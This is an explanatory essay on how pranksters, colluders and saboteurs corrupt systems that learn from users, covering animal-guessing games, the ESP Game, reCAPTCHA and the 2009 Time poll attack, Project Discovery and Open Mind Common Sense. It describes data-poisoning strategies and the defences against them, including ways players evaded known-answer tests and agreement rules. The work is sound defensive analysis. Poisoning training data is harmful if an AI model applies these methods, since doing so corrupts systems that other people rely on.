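# Pranksters and Saboteurs in Systems That Learn from Players and Users

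## How a system learns from its players, and how players can mislead it

Many computer systems learn partly from the people who use them. Players of a labelling game supply the words that a search engine uses to find pictures. Volunteers type everyday facts into a public database. People who chat with a language model press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the company uses these ratings to train the next model. A contributor is anyone whose play, text, votes or feedback a system learns from.

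Learning from players is cheap, and it gives a system knowledge that a small staff could never write down. But anyone can take part, and some people joke, cheat or attack the system. Computer scientists use the term data poisoning for the deliberate corruption of a model through its training data. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes an attacker who can alter a small fraction of that data and does so to make the trained system serve the attacker's goals.

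Animal-guessing programs are among the oldest systems that learn from their players, and they are simple enough to show the whole process. The programmer John Walker wrote one in April 1974, and magazines were printing sample runs two years later.

### From an answer to a stored fact

Such a game might run on a public website. The player thinks of an animal, and the program asks yes-or-no questions and then guesses. The program keeps a table with a row for each animal and a column for each question. Each cell records how many players answered yes and how many answered no. One player thinks of a bat. The program has no row for bats and guesses a sparrow, so it asks her for the animal's name and a question that would distinguish it from a sparrow. She types "bat" and "Does it have fur?"

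After collecting contributions, a system may screen them. The site might block swear words or hold new animals until a moderator has looked at them. Akinator, a commercial game that guesses characters, shows a player's picture only after a moderator accepts it, and its rules limit new characters to public figures. A per-example filter judges each contribution separately, while a per-user filter judges a contributor by all of their contributions together. The early games mostly had neither. Walker recalls in *The Animal Episode* that most versions had "no correctness tests". In the sample run in Creative Computing (1976), for example, a player describes a goat as an animal that gives milk and eats tin cans, and the program accepts the description and adds the goat to its list of animals.

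Aggregation merges what many contributors have said on the same point. Suppose 50 people have played the bat honestly, and 48 answered yes to fur while 2 hit the wrong key. The program goes by the majority, so the two slips do no harm. If a cell holds *y* yeses and *n* noes, with yes in the majority, a saboteur needs *y* − *n* + 1 false noes to reverse it, which is 47 in this case. Only two are needed on the day after the bat first appears, when the cell holds a single yes.

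Players can mislead a guessing game much more easily about a rarely chosen object, such as an axolotl, than about a cat or a dog. Mental Floss' *How Electronic 20 Questions Games Work* argues that players have trouble corrupting 20Q, a game that the Canadian inventor Robin Burgener began in 1988, with deliberate wrong answers, because the software replays the same objects with many different people. That is probably right for objects that thousands of people have played. But when a player thinks of an object that is new to 20Q, as Scienceline explains, the software attaches that one player's answers to it, and no other answers can correct them until someone else thinks of the same object.

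Operators can also switch off the protection. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a live chat assistant whose replies came from crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online. Workers normally had to agree on a reply before it went out. To keep the assistant quick, its operators waived this rule whenever only one or two workers were present, so the spammers, flirts and abusive workers they met during the deployment could send replies without agreement from others.

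The last steps are update and reuse. The site writes the new counts into the table and uses them in the next player's game. Reuse creates a loop, because the site puts a question typed by one visitor to strangers, whose answers also become data. Walker used this loop to correct errors. When a later player contradicted an entry, his program determined whether the question could be answered either way for that animal, and if it could not, deleted the older entry. This rule corrects honest mistakes well, but it favors the latest player's answer over all earlier ones, so a determined joker could presumably use it to delete true entries.

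### Four motives for a false answer

A careless player gives false input by mistake, because he thinks bats have feathers or hits the wrong key. A prankster gives false or absurd input for amusement, such as an animal named "my brother Kevin" with the question "Does it smell?" If the site awards a point for each new animal, a player who wants to top the score list will enter bat, brown bat, batt and bat2. He doesn't mean to mislead the game, but accurate entries take longer. A saboteur gives false input to change what the system learns, as a sheep farmer might if he wanted the game to tell schoolchildren that wolves hunt people. Contributors of any of these kinds form a colluding group if they coordinate their input outside the system.

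A single answer seldom reveals the motive. The player with the tin-can goat may have been joking or repeating what people say about goats. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, classified the behaviour of 1,000 paid crowd workers but concede that a response by itself cannot show what the worker intended. Motive matters for detection because it shapes the pattern across many answers, and filters have to rely on that pattern.

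Careless errors scatter, so more plays dilute them, but deliberate errors all push the system in the same direction. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small program to tell safe messages from offensive ones and let simulated bad users supply half the data. The error rate was 4% with honest users alone, 16% when the bad users labelled messages at random, and 31% when they deliberately flipped the labels. Part of the gap between random and flipped labels may arise because a random yes-or-no label is often right by luck.

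Pranksters choose funny answers, which are rare, and survey researchers have used this to detect them. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* describes a screen that the educational psychologist Joseph Robinson-Cimpian applied to more than 11,800 pupils at 22 Wisconsin high schools. He picked ten items that a bored teenager might enjoy answering falsely, such as being blind or exceptionally tall. Dropping the pupils who gave three or more such answers, under 2% of the sample, shrank the measured gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between heterosexual pupils and lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning pupils by more than two-thirds. The screen cannot prove that any particular pupil was joking, and it may discard some whose unusual answers were true.

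The same arithmetic applies to the animal table. If 10,000 people play, twenty of them honestly think of an axolotl, and one in a hundred of the others picks it as a joke, then jokers supply five-sixths of the answers in the axolotl's row. They barely affect the dog's row. Fan, Miller and colleagues (2006) found the same uneven effect in *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*. "Jokesters" distorted some results considerably more than careless respondents did, and the risk was in research on small groups such as adoptees and immigrants.

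Haste is another sign of people who cheat for points or pay. Gadiraju and colleagues put two easy known-answer tests (questions whose correct answers the organisers already know) into their survey, and 432 of the 1,000 workers failed at least one. Nearly 60% of those who failed were what the researchers call "fast deceivers", who pasted one reply into several boxes or typed gibberish, and who finished soonest. Removing the points for speed would presumably remove many fast deceivers, but it would do nothing about jokers. Of the 233 workers who passed both tests but still gave flawed answers, over a fifth were "smart deceivers", who followed the format of each question but filled it with irrelevant words. The tests also had false positives, since about 6% of the workers whom the experts classified had given valid answers but failed a test question, apparently through inattention.

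The saboteur is the hardest to find because he has a reason to look honest. The sheep farmer can answer truthfully about bats, cats and sparrows for a month and lie only about wolves. His overall record will be better than the careless player's, so a per-user filter based on averages will pass him. The wolf row might give him away if its counts shift suddenly or if the shift comes from a handful of accounts. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, includes a real case. One respondent reported that a partner firm's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labeling. These employees were trained insiders and could easily have passed as merely slow.

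### When the system changes, for whom, and through what input

Under online learning the operator's system updates continuously, as input arrives. My-brother-Kevin is in the table the moment the prankster presses Enter. Under batch retraining the operator collects data for a time, screens it, and then trains a new version, so Kevin sits in a queue all week where somebody may notice him. Alexander (1996), in *animal.icn*, wrote a miniature of this. His animal game asks at the end of a session for permission to keep what it learned, and stores the result in a text file that a person can correct by hand. (If the player who gives permission is also the one who typed the jokes, the question is not much of a barrier; the file is.)

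*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) says poisoning matters most in continuously updated models. The main reason is that the attacker gets feedback. In the usual batch setting, according to *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023), an attacker alters the data once, before training begins. Against an online learner, the attacker can see the effect of each false label before choosing the next. If the operator retrains in batches every week, the attacker can still play each new version and adjust, but each experiment takes a week.

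*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) models two kinds of online attacker. The first cares only about the final state of the system, like the farmer who needs the wolf row to be wrong on the day the school class logs in. The second wants the system to perform badly throughout, like a vandal who would be happy with bad guesses all month. The paper assumes that both know the learning method in detail, and that the first also sees the entire stream of honest data, including the part that has yet to arrive. Hardly any player of a web game knows this much, so such results are best read as worst cases.

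A second choice is whether the operator runs one shared model or a separate copy for each user. With separate copies, a prankster fools only himself. Sinclair and Colton's *Animal.Net* describes both arrangements in an animal game they adapted for a classroom network. In the stand-alone version, pupils saw almost no questions except those they had typed themselves. Once all the machines fed one database, every pupil saw the whole class's entries, with the class's "humour, and spelling". But by their account, the stand-alone program never guessed correctly unless the player had forgotten teaching it the animal. A copy that learns from one person contains only what that person has told it, which is why operators keep returning to shared models despite the risk from pranksters.

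The cases also differ in whether a contributor can send text, labels or only approval. In the animal game, typing a new question is text, answering yes or no is a label, and clicking "good guess" is approval. Text gives a malicious player the most room, because he can put his own words in front of strangers, but it also gives him the most chances to reveal himself. Gadiraju and colleagues found that bad workers' answers became less acceptable as the questions demanded more effort; a task title was easier to fake than a task description. A deliberately false yes looks exactly like an honest mistake. A player who can only approve can do no more than make the system favour something it already produces, and a reviewer who reads the log sees only clicks.

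### Arrived, repeated, learned

Accounts of these episodes tend to conflate three outcomes: the system receives bad input, repeats it, or learns from it, so that its later behaviour changes.

A log of the inputs is enough to show that an input reached the system. For example, the site's records might show that somebody typed "my brother Kevin" at 9.14 on Tuesday. They wouldn't show whether that entry is in the table, because a moderator may have deleted it at 9.15.

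Showing that a system has repeated what a player taught it requires both the output and the input that led to it. A screenshot of the animal-guessing game asking "Does it smell?" shows that the question appeared, but not whether it came from the stored table or from something the same player had typed a minute before. The old BASIC version adds new animals as the player supplies them, but Microsoft's *Basic Computer Games* notes that it has no save feature. A joke can therefore come back to the same player several times in an afternoon and be gone when the program closes. Chatbots can similarly echo a user's phrase within one conversation without any change to the underlying model.

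To establish learning, an investigator has to show that the effect outlasts the session and, in a shared model, that it reaches people who never sent the bad input. Even then, the cause may be unclear. Stanford's *21questions expected output 4*, a sample run of a learning guessing game, includes the stored question "Are you going to keep hitting yes?" It is not known whether players added this joke or an instructor planted it for fun. The best evidence is a comparison between two versions of the system that differ only in the suspect data. This is easy with the animal table, where an investigator can subtract the prankster's counts and play again. With a large neural network, it means training a second model, which is expensive, and few operators do it for an outsider's benefit. Ju and colleagues could make the comparison because they had planted the false labels themselves. Removing exactly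 those examples reduced the error rate from 31% to 8%.

A system can also learn from players without repeating their words. People who play the farmer's version of the game will see a wrong guess now and then, and perhaps a wolf where a tiger should be, but none of the sentences he wrote.

### Why the record of successful attacks is incomplete

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that there is no established procedure for reporting attacks on AI systems. By their count of July 2026, the OECD's monitor held over 16,600 entries and the AI Incident Database over 1,500. But most of the databases draw on press articles rather than reports from the organisations concerned, and the one collection built from anonymous reports had 32 entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes "confidence modifiers"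 that mark how sure an analyst is when a public report leaves out details. Bieringer and colleagues count an event as a security incident only if it leads to harm of a listed kind, such as injury, damage to property or a breach of legal rights, so Kevin would not qualify and the wolves probably would not either.

Many operators would not know that their system had been attacked. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a set of interviews with organisations about the security of their learning systems, found that security engineers mostly had no means of detecting or responding to attacks on these systems. The interviewees did worry about poisoning, perhaps because Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, was so well known. Operators who notice a problem may still be unable to classify it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of respondents said that somebody or something had circumvented their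 AI systems, but only five described an attack specific to machine learning, and two of those were poisoning. Another respondent had seen a model fail just as a poisoned one would, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had let one family of malware swamp the training data.

The gaps are unlikely to be random, because pranksters want an audience and post their own screenshots, while a saboteur succeeds only as long as nobody looks at the wolf row. Records based on press reports therefore probably contain far too many jokes relative to quiet sabotage, and they cannot be used to estimate how common such sabotage is.

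## The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA: accepting what strangers agree on

The early animal-guessing programs stored whatever a single player typed. The ESP Game, which went online in August 2003, stored a word only after two strangers had typed it for the same picture. This is an agreement rule, meaning that the system accepts an answer only when independent contributors give the same one.

*Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) describes the ESP Game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish designed to get labels for all the pictures on the web. Search engines then relied on surrounding text to find pictures, and Google's first result for "car" was a map of Chicago. The ESP Game was a game with a purpose, meaning one that produces useful data as a by-product of play. Others followed, including Verbosity, which collected everyday facts.

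### How two strangers label a picture

Every 30 seconds the server pairs the waiting players at random. Partners see the same picture but don't know each other's identity and cannot communicate. Suppose the picture shows a handbag. One player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse". As soon as both players have typed the same word, the server stores it as a label, gives them both points and shows the next picture. A game lasts two and a half minutes, and a pair that agrees on all 15 pictures earns a large bonus.

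Players of the ESP Game are told only to "think like each other", not to describe the picture. But describing it is the easiest way to match, since the picture is the only thing partners share.

Once a pair has agreed on "purse", the word becomes taboo for that picture. Later pairs see it listed and cannot type it, so they have to find another word, preferably a more specific one. When pairs keep passing on a picture because the obvious words have run out, the server retires the picture for several months.

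In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced almost 1.3 million labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had never played to judge the labels on 20 pictures, and they thought only 1.7% of the words had nothing to do with the picture. The 20 pictures were chosen from those with more than five labels, so the result applies best to pictures that many pairs had seen. It also comes from a period with no known attack.

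### What random pairing does to a colluding group

The designers worried most about a cheating strategy spreading among players. Somebody might post on a popular website that everyone should type "a" for every picture. If two players who had read the post were paired, they would match instantly, collect the points and attach "a" to 15 pictures in a row.

Random pairing rarely puts two colluders together while their group is small. If *c* of the *n* waiting players are colluders, the first member of a pair is a colluder with probability *c*/*n*, and the second is then another one with probability (*c* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so both are colluders with probability *c*(*c* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)). If the server accepts a word only after three independent pairs agree on it, the probability that three given pairs all consist of colluders is the cube of that number.

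| Colluders among 1,000 players | One given pair is two colluders | Three given pairs all are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009% (1 in 11,100) | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 500 | 25% | 1.6% (1 in 64) |

Ten colluders would do little harm even without the second layer of protection. If 1,000 people, including the ten, played around the clock, they would play 288,000 games a day, and two of the colluders would be paired in about 26 of them. The colluders could produce at most 390 false labels a day, while everyone else, at the rate people actually played, would produce about 2.8 million.

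But *n* is the number of people waiting to play, which can be far smaller than the number who have signed up. If the ten colluders log on at four in the morning, when only ten other people are playing, the chance that a given pair consists of two colluders rises to 24%. The real game was much closer to this case than to one with a thousand players. Pairs produced 3.89 labels a minute, so 1.3 million labels represent about 5,400 hours of play over four months, or fewer than two pairs at a time on average.

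When few people were online, the server could also separate friends by pairing a live player with a recording of one side of an earlier game, including the timing of each guess. Cheaters could not coordinate with an honest player's recording made before their scheme began. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to use recordings in bulk if a cheating strategy spread, and to return to live partners once the cheaters had given up. The server also refused to pair two players with the same internet address, which blocked the simplest way for someone to act as their own partner.

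The designers describe a threshold for how many pairs must agree on a word, but they ran the game with it set to one. A threshold of three would have made a small group of colluders almost harmless, but it would have done much less against a large group because the three pairs need not be consecutive. If ten pairs see a picture and half of all players are colluders, the chance that at least three pairs consist entirely of colluders is 47%.

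To detect a large group of colluders, von Ahn and Dabbish proposed monitoring the average time pairs take to agree. Honest pairs took about 15 seconds per label. If pairs of colluders take two seconds, 500 colluders among 1,000 players would lower the overall average to about 12 seconds, which an operator would notice. Ten colluders would lower it by only about a thousandth of a second. The check therefore catches groups large enough to defeat random pairing, unless the colluders wait before typing.

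Another proposal would make every agreed word taboo for the rest of the pair's session, so that "a" would work only once. Colluders could respond by typing "one" for the first picture, "two" for the second and so on. If the threshold required agreement from more than one pair, "one" would become a label for a picture only if that picture came up first in several games between colluders.

### The word "bequeathing"

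Google licensed the ESP Game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, in August 2006. Within weeks, players were meeting partners who typed "carcinoma", "accretion" or "diphosphonate" whatever the picture showed. Several players discussed this in the comments on *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by the Google engineer Matt Cutts. One had seen "diphosphonate" on the off-limits list for a picture it didn't fit, so Google's system had presumably accepted it as a label. Another made several honest guesses that failed, then pasted in seven of the strange words and scored with "bequeathing", which the partner had entered along with "yellow" and "stamp".

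The commenters suspected advertising spammers, a faulty computer-controlled partner or a secret experiment by Google, but none of them could prove it. The spread of the words is easier to explain. Players could look at their partner's guesses, so anyone who met a colluder learned the password and could use it in the next game. The pairing formula uses a fixed number of colluders, but each game could add another. Players could join in without visiting a website or meaning any harm, just because they wanted points.

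Google apparently began filtering out the words early in 2007. One commenter pointed out that this filter was easy to write because hardly anybody types such words honestly. If the group had chosen "blue", a filter would have had to discard many correct labels. The comments are good evidence that nonsense passed the agreement rule at least occasionally, but they don't show whether it ever affected Google's image search.

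### Points for the obvious word

Even players who never cheat have a reason to avoid the most useful labels. Jain and Parkes (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, modelled the ESP Game as a choice in two stages. A player first chooses between low effort, where she thinks only of the most common words for the picture, and high effort, where she draws on every word that people might use. She then decides in what order to type the words she has thought of. She wants to match as early as possible, on any word, because every match earns the same points and time is limited.

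Jain and Parkes proved that low effort, entering the most common words first, is a strict Bayesian-Nash equilibrium. If her partner plays this way, a player does worse on average by doing anything else, given what she can know about the partner's words. For a picture of an oak, the partner will probably start with "tree", so starting with "oak" only delays the match, and trying to remember the species uses a place on the list that "leaves" could have had. The result holds however common or rare the words are. The model includes no penalty for thinking harder, and adding one would presumably strengthen the result.

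The model leaves out taboo words, which are meant to make players enter less obvious words than "tree". It also provides weaker evidence that changing the rewards would help. When players prefer to match on rare words, starting with common ones is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium, but Jain and Parkes could not establish when starting with rare ones would be.

Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, wrote a program that played Google's version of the game, taboo words included, without seeing the pictures. It had learned from existing labels which words tend to follow which others, so the taboo words, meant to make the game harder, gave it clues to what was in the picture. When "car" and "suv" were taboo, it typed "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched its human partner on "truck". Over 205 games, it found a match for 69% of all pictures and 81% of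 those with at least one taboo word.

The researchers also measured how much information each label added. If their model gives a word probability *p* of coming next, the word carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a word with a probability of one half carries one bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. The first label on a picture carried 9.2 bits on average and the fifth only 7.5. Much of the later labelling was repetitive. For example, 81% of the pictures labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

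As Robertson and colleagues stress, none of these labels need be wrong. But one commenter on Cutts's post did predict outright errors. If a photograph of a dog has the word "cat" printed underneath and "dog" is off limits, both players will type "cat", since each can expect the other to see it. The blind program is also a security problem. Two copies given the same taboo words would always make the same first guess, and the server would record an agreement even though neither had used the image.

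Robertson and colleagues proposed awarding points in proportion to the information in a word, so that "red" would earn little on an image already labelled "sunset" and "sky" but more on one labelled "face" and "nose". Google already awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but the difference was too small to matter. In 95% of cases the program's first guess was the same whether it played for matches or for points. They also proposed a delay, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds. They had not tried these rules on players. A steeper reward for surprising words might well improve honest labels, but it would give the most points to "diphosphonate", so the game would also need to require several pairs to agree on a label before accepting it.

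### When there are only two possible answers

An agreement rule is much stronger when players can type any word, because two people typing at random will almost never match. Yu and Yan's *Security Design in Human Computation Games* examines the case where players only decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Two players who press keys at random will then agree on the wrong animal a quarter of the time, as often as two colluders would be paired if half of all players were colluding.

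Deliberate cheating is also easy. The ESP Game accepts any word that appears on both lists, so two players will always match if one types both "cat" and "dog" and the other types either. Taboo words make this worse because the first word to become taboo will normally be the correct one, and players can then agree only on the wrong one. The speed alarm fails because honest players have nothing to think about, so they are fast too.

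Yu and Yan distinguish cheats who want to pollute the data from cheats who only want points, and they found that an early design of their game would have helped both. It had two teams of two, and a light showed each player whether the keyboard was locked. If a player had pressed "c" and the light turned green again without a win, her partner must have pressed "d". After a few rounds, two strangers could infer that they both intended to press the same key every time, or to name the wrong animal every time. They could do this without any earlier contact, so random pairing would not have stopped them.

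They removed the light and allowed each player one guess per picture. They also made the first team to disagree lose the round, so that players would lose points by looking for an accomplice. To catch players who still managed to cheat, they proposed a known-answer test that randomly mixed in pictures the organisers had labelled themselves. This per-user filter would blacklist anyone who kept getting these pictures wrong and discard all of that player's labels.

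In a two-choice game, a player who clicks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten test pictures right, and a player who reverses every answer fails on the first. A saboteur who reverses one answer in ten passes all ten about a third of the time, and more often if the organisers allow an occasional mistake. More test pictures would catch him, but each one uses up a turn that could have produced a new label. In a pilot study, Yu and Yan's players labelled 1,613 pictures with 98.3% accuracy. They were volunteers from the researchers' department and a local software company, and the pilot included no test pictures, so the defences remained largely untested.

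### reCAPTCHA: a test with every answer

A CAPTCHA is distorted text that a website asks visitors to type to keep out automated programs. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues used what visitors typed to digitise old books and newspapers. They included a test with a known answer in every contribution.

Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. If they disagreed on a word, or the word was not in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to a visitor alongside a control word whose reading was known. It distorted both words further and put them in random order. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let him through and counted his other answer as a vote on the unknown word. Otherwise, that answer did not count.

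reCAPTCHA counted each human answer as one vote and each text-recognition program's reading as half a vote, and it accepted a reading that had at least 2.5 votes. Two people who agreed with each other and with one program were therefore enough, which settled about two-thirds of the words. If the first three people agreed on a reading that neither program had produced, the system accepted it and could then use the word as a control word for other people. On 50 articles from the New York Times archive, the method got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program.

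Because reCAPTCHA turned accepted readings into control words, an attacker's wrong answers could become part of the test. Von Ahn and colleagues addressed this in a note and called such poisoning infeasible. They calculated that an attacker would have to guess three control words at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵. This estimate is sound for a program that cannot read the words. A human attacker could read them, but he could not choose which unknown word he received, and he needed two other attackers to receive the same one.

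### The 2009 Time poll

Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, tested this in April 2009. They wanted "moot", the board's founder, to win Time magazine's online poll for the world's most influential person, and the initials of the top 21 names to spell "Marblecake, also the game", an in-joke. Milian (2009), in *Time poll crowns 4chan founder moot ‘most influential person’*, notes that this would explain how the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim came second, since the message needed an A there.

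At first this was easy. According to Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009), anyone could vote by requesting a certain web address, and the group wrote programs that did so thousands of times a minute. Then Time added reCAPTCHA, the programs stopped working, and other people's votes turned the message into nonsense. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) reports that the group failed to write a program that could read the words and tried to poison reCAPTCHA instead.

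The members planned to type the control word correctly and "penis" for the unknown word, thousands of times. If the system accepted this answer for enough unknown words, some of those words would become control words, and a program that always typed "penis" could vote again. The members were pranksters as well as saboteurs, and part of the appeal was the thought of digital books with the word scattered through them for years.

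The group had found a weakness in the known-answer test, which works only if people cannot tell which item is the test. It circulated guidelines for recognising the control word by its appearance and type. Ben Maurer, reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, replied in the comments that people did only a "so-so job" of this. But anyone who did recognise the control word could pass every time and type anything for the other word.

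The flood failed because of the agreement rule and the volume of traffic. Von Ahn wrote to Music Machinery that reCAPTCHA served over 400 million challenges a week and sent each unknown word to several random users. The group had typed about 200,000 answers in all and would have needed at least a hundred times as many to have any effect. Maurer added that the system also had filters for people who always typed offensive answers. When a reader objected that a flood of "cabbage" would pass such filters, Maurer answered that a false result was "essentially impossible" even without the filters.

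Their figures allow a rough check. Suppose all 200,000 answers were obscene and arrived within one week. They would make up one in 2,000 of that week's 400 million answers, and the chance that the first three answers for a given unknown word were all obscene would be 1 in 8 billion. At the ratio of challenges to deciphered words in the 2008 paper, 400 million challenges would decipher about 150 million words. The expected number of corrupted words is about 0.02, or 0.2 if one or two honest answers may arrive in between. With a hundred times as many obscene answers, around 18,000 words would be corrupted, which fits von Ahn's estimate of what the group would have needed.

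Even this overstates the danger, because most of the 200,000 were probably not part of the flood. The group soon gave up on poisoning because it could not wait for the effect, and switched to voting by hand. Its members then often typed only the control word and left the other out. The flood almost certainly corrupted no scanned text, but this conclusion rests on the operators' explanation and on arithmetic, since neither von Ahn nor Maurer mentions a search of the finished transcriptions.

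A core team of about a dozen, with some helpers, typed up to 200 poll votes a minute between them, and the most devoted spent more than 40 hours on it. The message was complete when Time published the result. Within about two weeks, the same people had failed to corrupt the transcriptions but succeeded in rigging the poll. The poll was easier to manipulate chiefly because each vote went to the candidate they chose and counted at once, while each obscene answer went to a random word and needed two matching answers to count.

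reCAPTCHA did make the attack much more expensive. In a support thread, Scott C's *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA* (2009), Maurer put the number of votes before its introduction at tens of millions. He advised poll operators to look for outliers such as too many votes from one address, and to remove suspicious votes soon but not instantly. An operator should pretend to count a suspected vote and delete it later, which denies the attacker immediate feedback.

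### Project Discovery: when honest players agree on the wrong answer

The arithmetic of repeated agreement holds only if errors are independent. Honest players can break that assumption, as they did in Project Discovery, a game inside the online space game EVE Online. They sorted microscope images by where in the cell a protein appeared, and the game accepted a classification if enough players chose it. *Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science* (Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues, 2018) reports that 322,006 people made nearly 33 million classifications within a year.

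Players chose "cytoplasm", the material that fills the cell around the nucleus, so often that it became a running joke. When the developers presented the project at a fan convention, viewers flooded the online chat with the word. Linzi Campbell, who worked on the project, told PC Gamer, in *How Eve Online players are helping medical science*, that players found cytoplasm the easiest to recognise. Adding players to the vote does not correct an error that most of them share.

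To correct this, the developers tied players' pay to their accuracy. Every ten or fifteen images, players received one whose answer the organisers already knew. The results set an accuracy rating, which determined how much in-game currency a player earned, and below a certain rating a player earned nothing. Players who mechanically clicked "cytoplasm" would then earn less whenever the test image showed something else.

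It is uncertain whether anyone had been clicking mechanically for the rewards. One player unlocked every reward within about 14 hours of the release. Campbell had expected this to take weeks, but she described it as dedication and did not allege cheating. In Alphr's *How EVE Online’s Project Discovery wrangled half a million players into helping science*, Attila Szantner, one of the organisers, said that many players never spent the currency at all, and concluded that they mostly wanted to help science. Unspent currency is only weak evidence of this, since people also collect points for their own sake.

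The new test could also misjudge players. In July 2017 the developers admitted in EVE Online's *Issue with Project Discovery Evaluation Set* that the images for evaluating newcomers had been too difficult, so many players had received extremely low accuracy ratings. They replaced the images and reset the low ratings to 50%. Players still took part in later phases, and The Scientist reports that more than 900,000 have contributed to one on sorting cells since 2020.

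## Open Mind Common Sense: facts from anyone on the web

Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, accepted a sentence from a single volunteer and later adjusted how much to trust it, whereas the ESP Game stored a word only after two strangers had agreed on it. Starting in 2000, the project used its website to ask the public for facts that everyone knows. In *Open Mind Common Sense*, Catherine Havasi, one of the founders, recalls calling this "harnessing the power of bored people on the internet".

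Such facts are hard to collect from books or web pages because people rarely state them. Someone who says "I bought groceries" doesn't add that he paid for them with money, as Havasi, Speer and Alonso explain in *ConceptNet 3*. Since 1984 a rival project, Cyc, had employed specialists to write everyday knowledge in formal logic. Open Mind instead took plain English so that people with no training could contribute, as Singh describes in *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge*.

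### From a sentence to a network

Contributors could type a sentence of their own, answer a question such as "What is one reason that you would ride a bicycle?", or fill the gaps in a frame such as "___ can be used to ___". By 2007 the project had about 14,000 registered English-speaking contributors and more than 700,000 pieces of information, an average of roughly 50 per contributor.

Software then turned the sentences into ConceptNet, a network of concepts linked by relations. The software corrected common spelling mistakes and compared each sentence with a list of patterns. "A bicycle is used for getting exercise" fits the pattern for the relation UsedFor, so it becomes a link from "bicycle" to "getting exercise".

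To recognise the same idea in different words, the software removed punctuation and very common words, cut the remaining words to their stems and put these in alphabetical order. "An endangered species of plant" became "endang plant speci". This made it easier for two contributors to agree, but it also merged some unrelated ideas. The usual stemming method reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so a sensible fact about one can become an absurd fact about the other even when nobody is playing a prank.

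The patterns could check a sentence's form but not its content, and one entry in the network read "A garage is for asdfghjkl". Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, describe an early version with over 1.6 million assertions, which software had generated from 700,000 sentences. At an average of more than two assertions per sentence, one joke could presumably produce several false links.

### One point for each supporter

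In ConceptNet 3 every assertion had a reliability score, which began at 1 for the person who entered the assertion. The score rose each time another contributor independently entered a sentence with the same meaning. Visitors to a newer version of the website could also vote an assertion up or down by one point. Most of the points came from repetition. The highest-scoring English assertion, "Dogs are a kind of animal", came from 101 people.

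The score affected what the system inferred. If cats and dogs shared many links, and the network recorded that dogs like to be stroked, the website might ask a visitor whether cats do too. The system ignored assertions with scores of zero or below when drawing these analogies. It weighted the rest in proportion to the logarithm of their score, which limits what a saboteur gains by repeating an assertion from many accounts. If the formula was the logarithm of the score plus one (so that new entries still count), an assertion with 101 supporters carried less than seven times the weight of an assertion with one.

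But a new entry started with a score above zero, so a joke could influence the analogies until one person voted against it. One vote could also remove a correct but obscure fact, so a vandal could have disabled many of these by clicking. A contributor could also correct an error by entering its negation. ConceptNet stored "People don't want to be hurt" as a well-supported negative fact, and recorded whether a statement was negative separately from how many people backed it.

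ConceptNet's *Verbosity, and one meeeelion sentences* (2009), a post on the developers' blog, gives figures that allow an estimate of how often people repeated an entry. About 542,600 English sentences had yielded about 504,700 distinct assertions. If each sentence produced one assertion, only about 37,900 sentences repeated an existing one, so at most that many assertions had a second supporter, and at least 92% rested on one sentence from one person. Because nobody had repeated these entries, only a vote could distinguish a fact from a joke.

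### How good the sentences were

In 2002 the project asked human judges to rate a random sample of the assertions it had collected. According to Havasi and colleagues' summary, the judges found three-quarters of them "largely true" and over four-fifths "largely objective and sensible". They thought 84% were common enough to know by high school.

Less than a fifth of the sample was therefore outright nonsense, since the rest was rated largely sensible. The share was probably well below that, because the same fifth also included personal opinions. About a quarter of the sample was not rated true, but that quarter would include honest mistakes and statements that are only sometimes true, as well as lies. So the ratings don't show how many contributors were joking.

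Havasi and colleagues report that assertions with scores of zero or below were mostly unhelpful or nonsensical, and seldom "false" in a meaningful way. Their examples are the garage and "Joe is a cat", which may well have been true of somebody's pet. Voters evidently recognised gibberish and private remarks, but it is much less clear that they would have voted against a plausible falsehood, or one they believed themselves.

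The design of the form also affected how often contributors agreed. A sister project in Brazil collected Portuguese sentences only through templates, and its assertions tended to have higher scores than the English ones, although the project was younger and smaller. Its most popular statement, that people sleep when they are tired, came from 318 people. Havasi and colleagues suggest that templates made contributors' sentences match more often. This makes repetition a more useful check, but templates also limit what people can say.

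### Verbosity: clues that work and facts that don't

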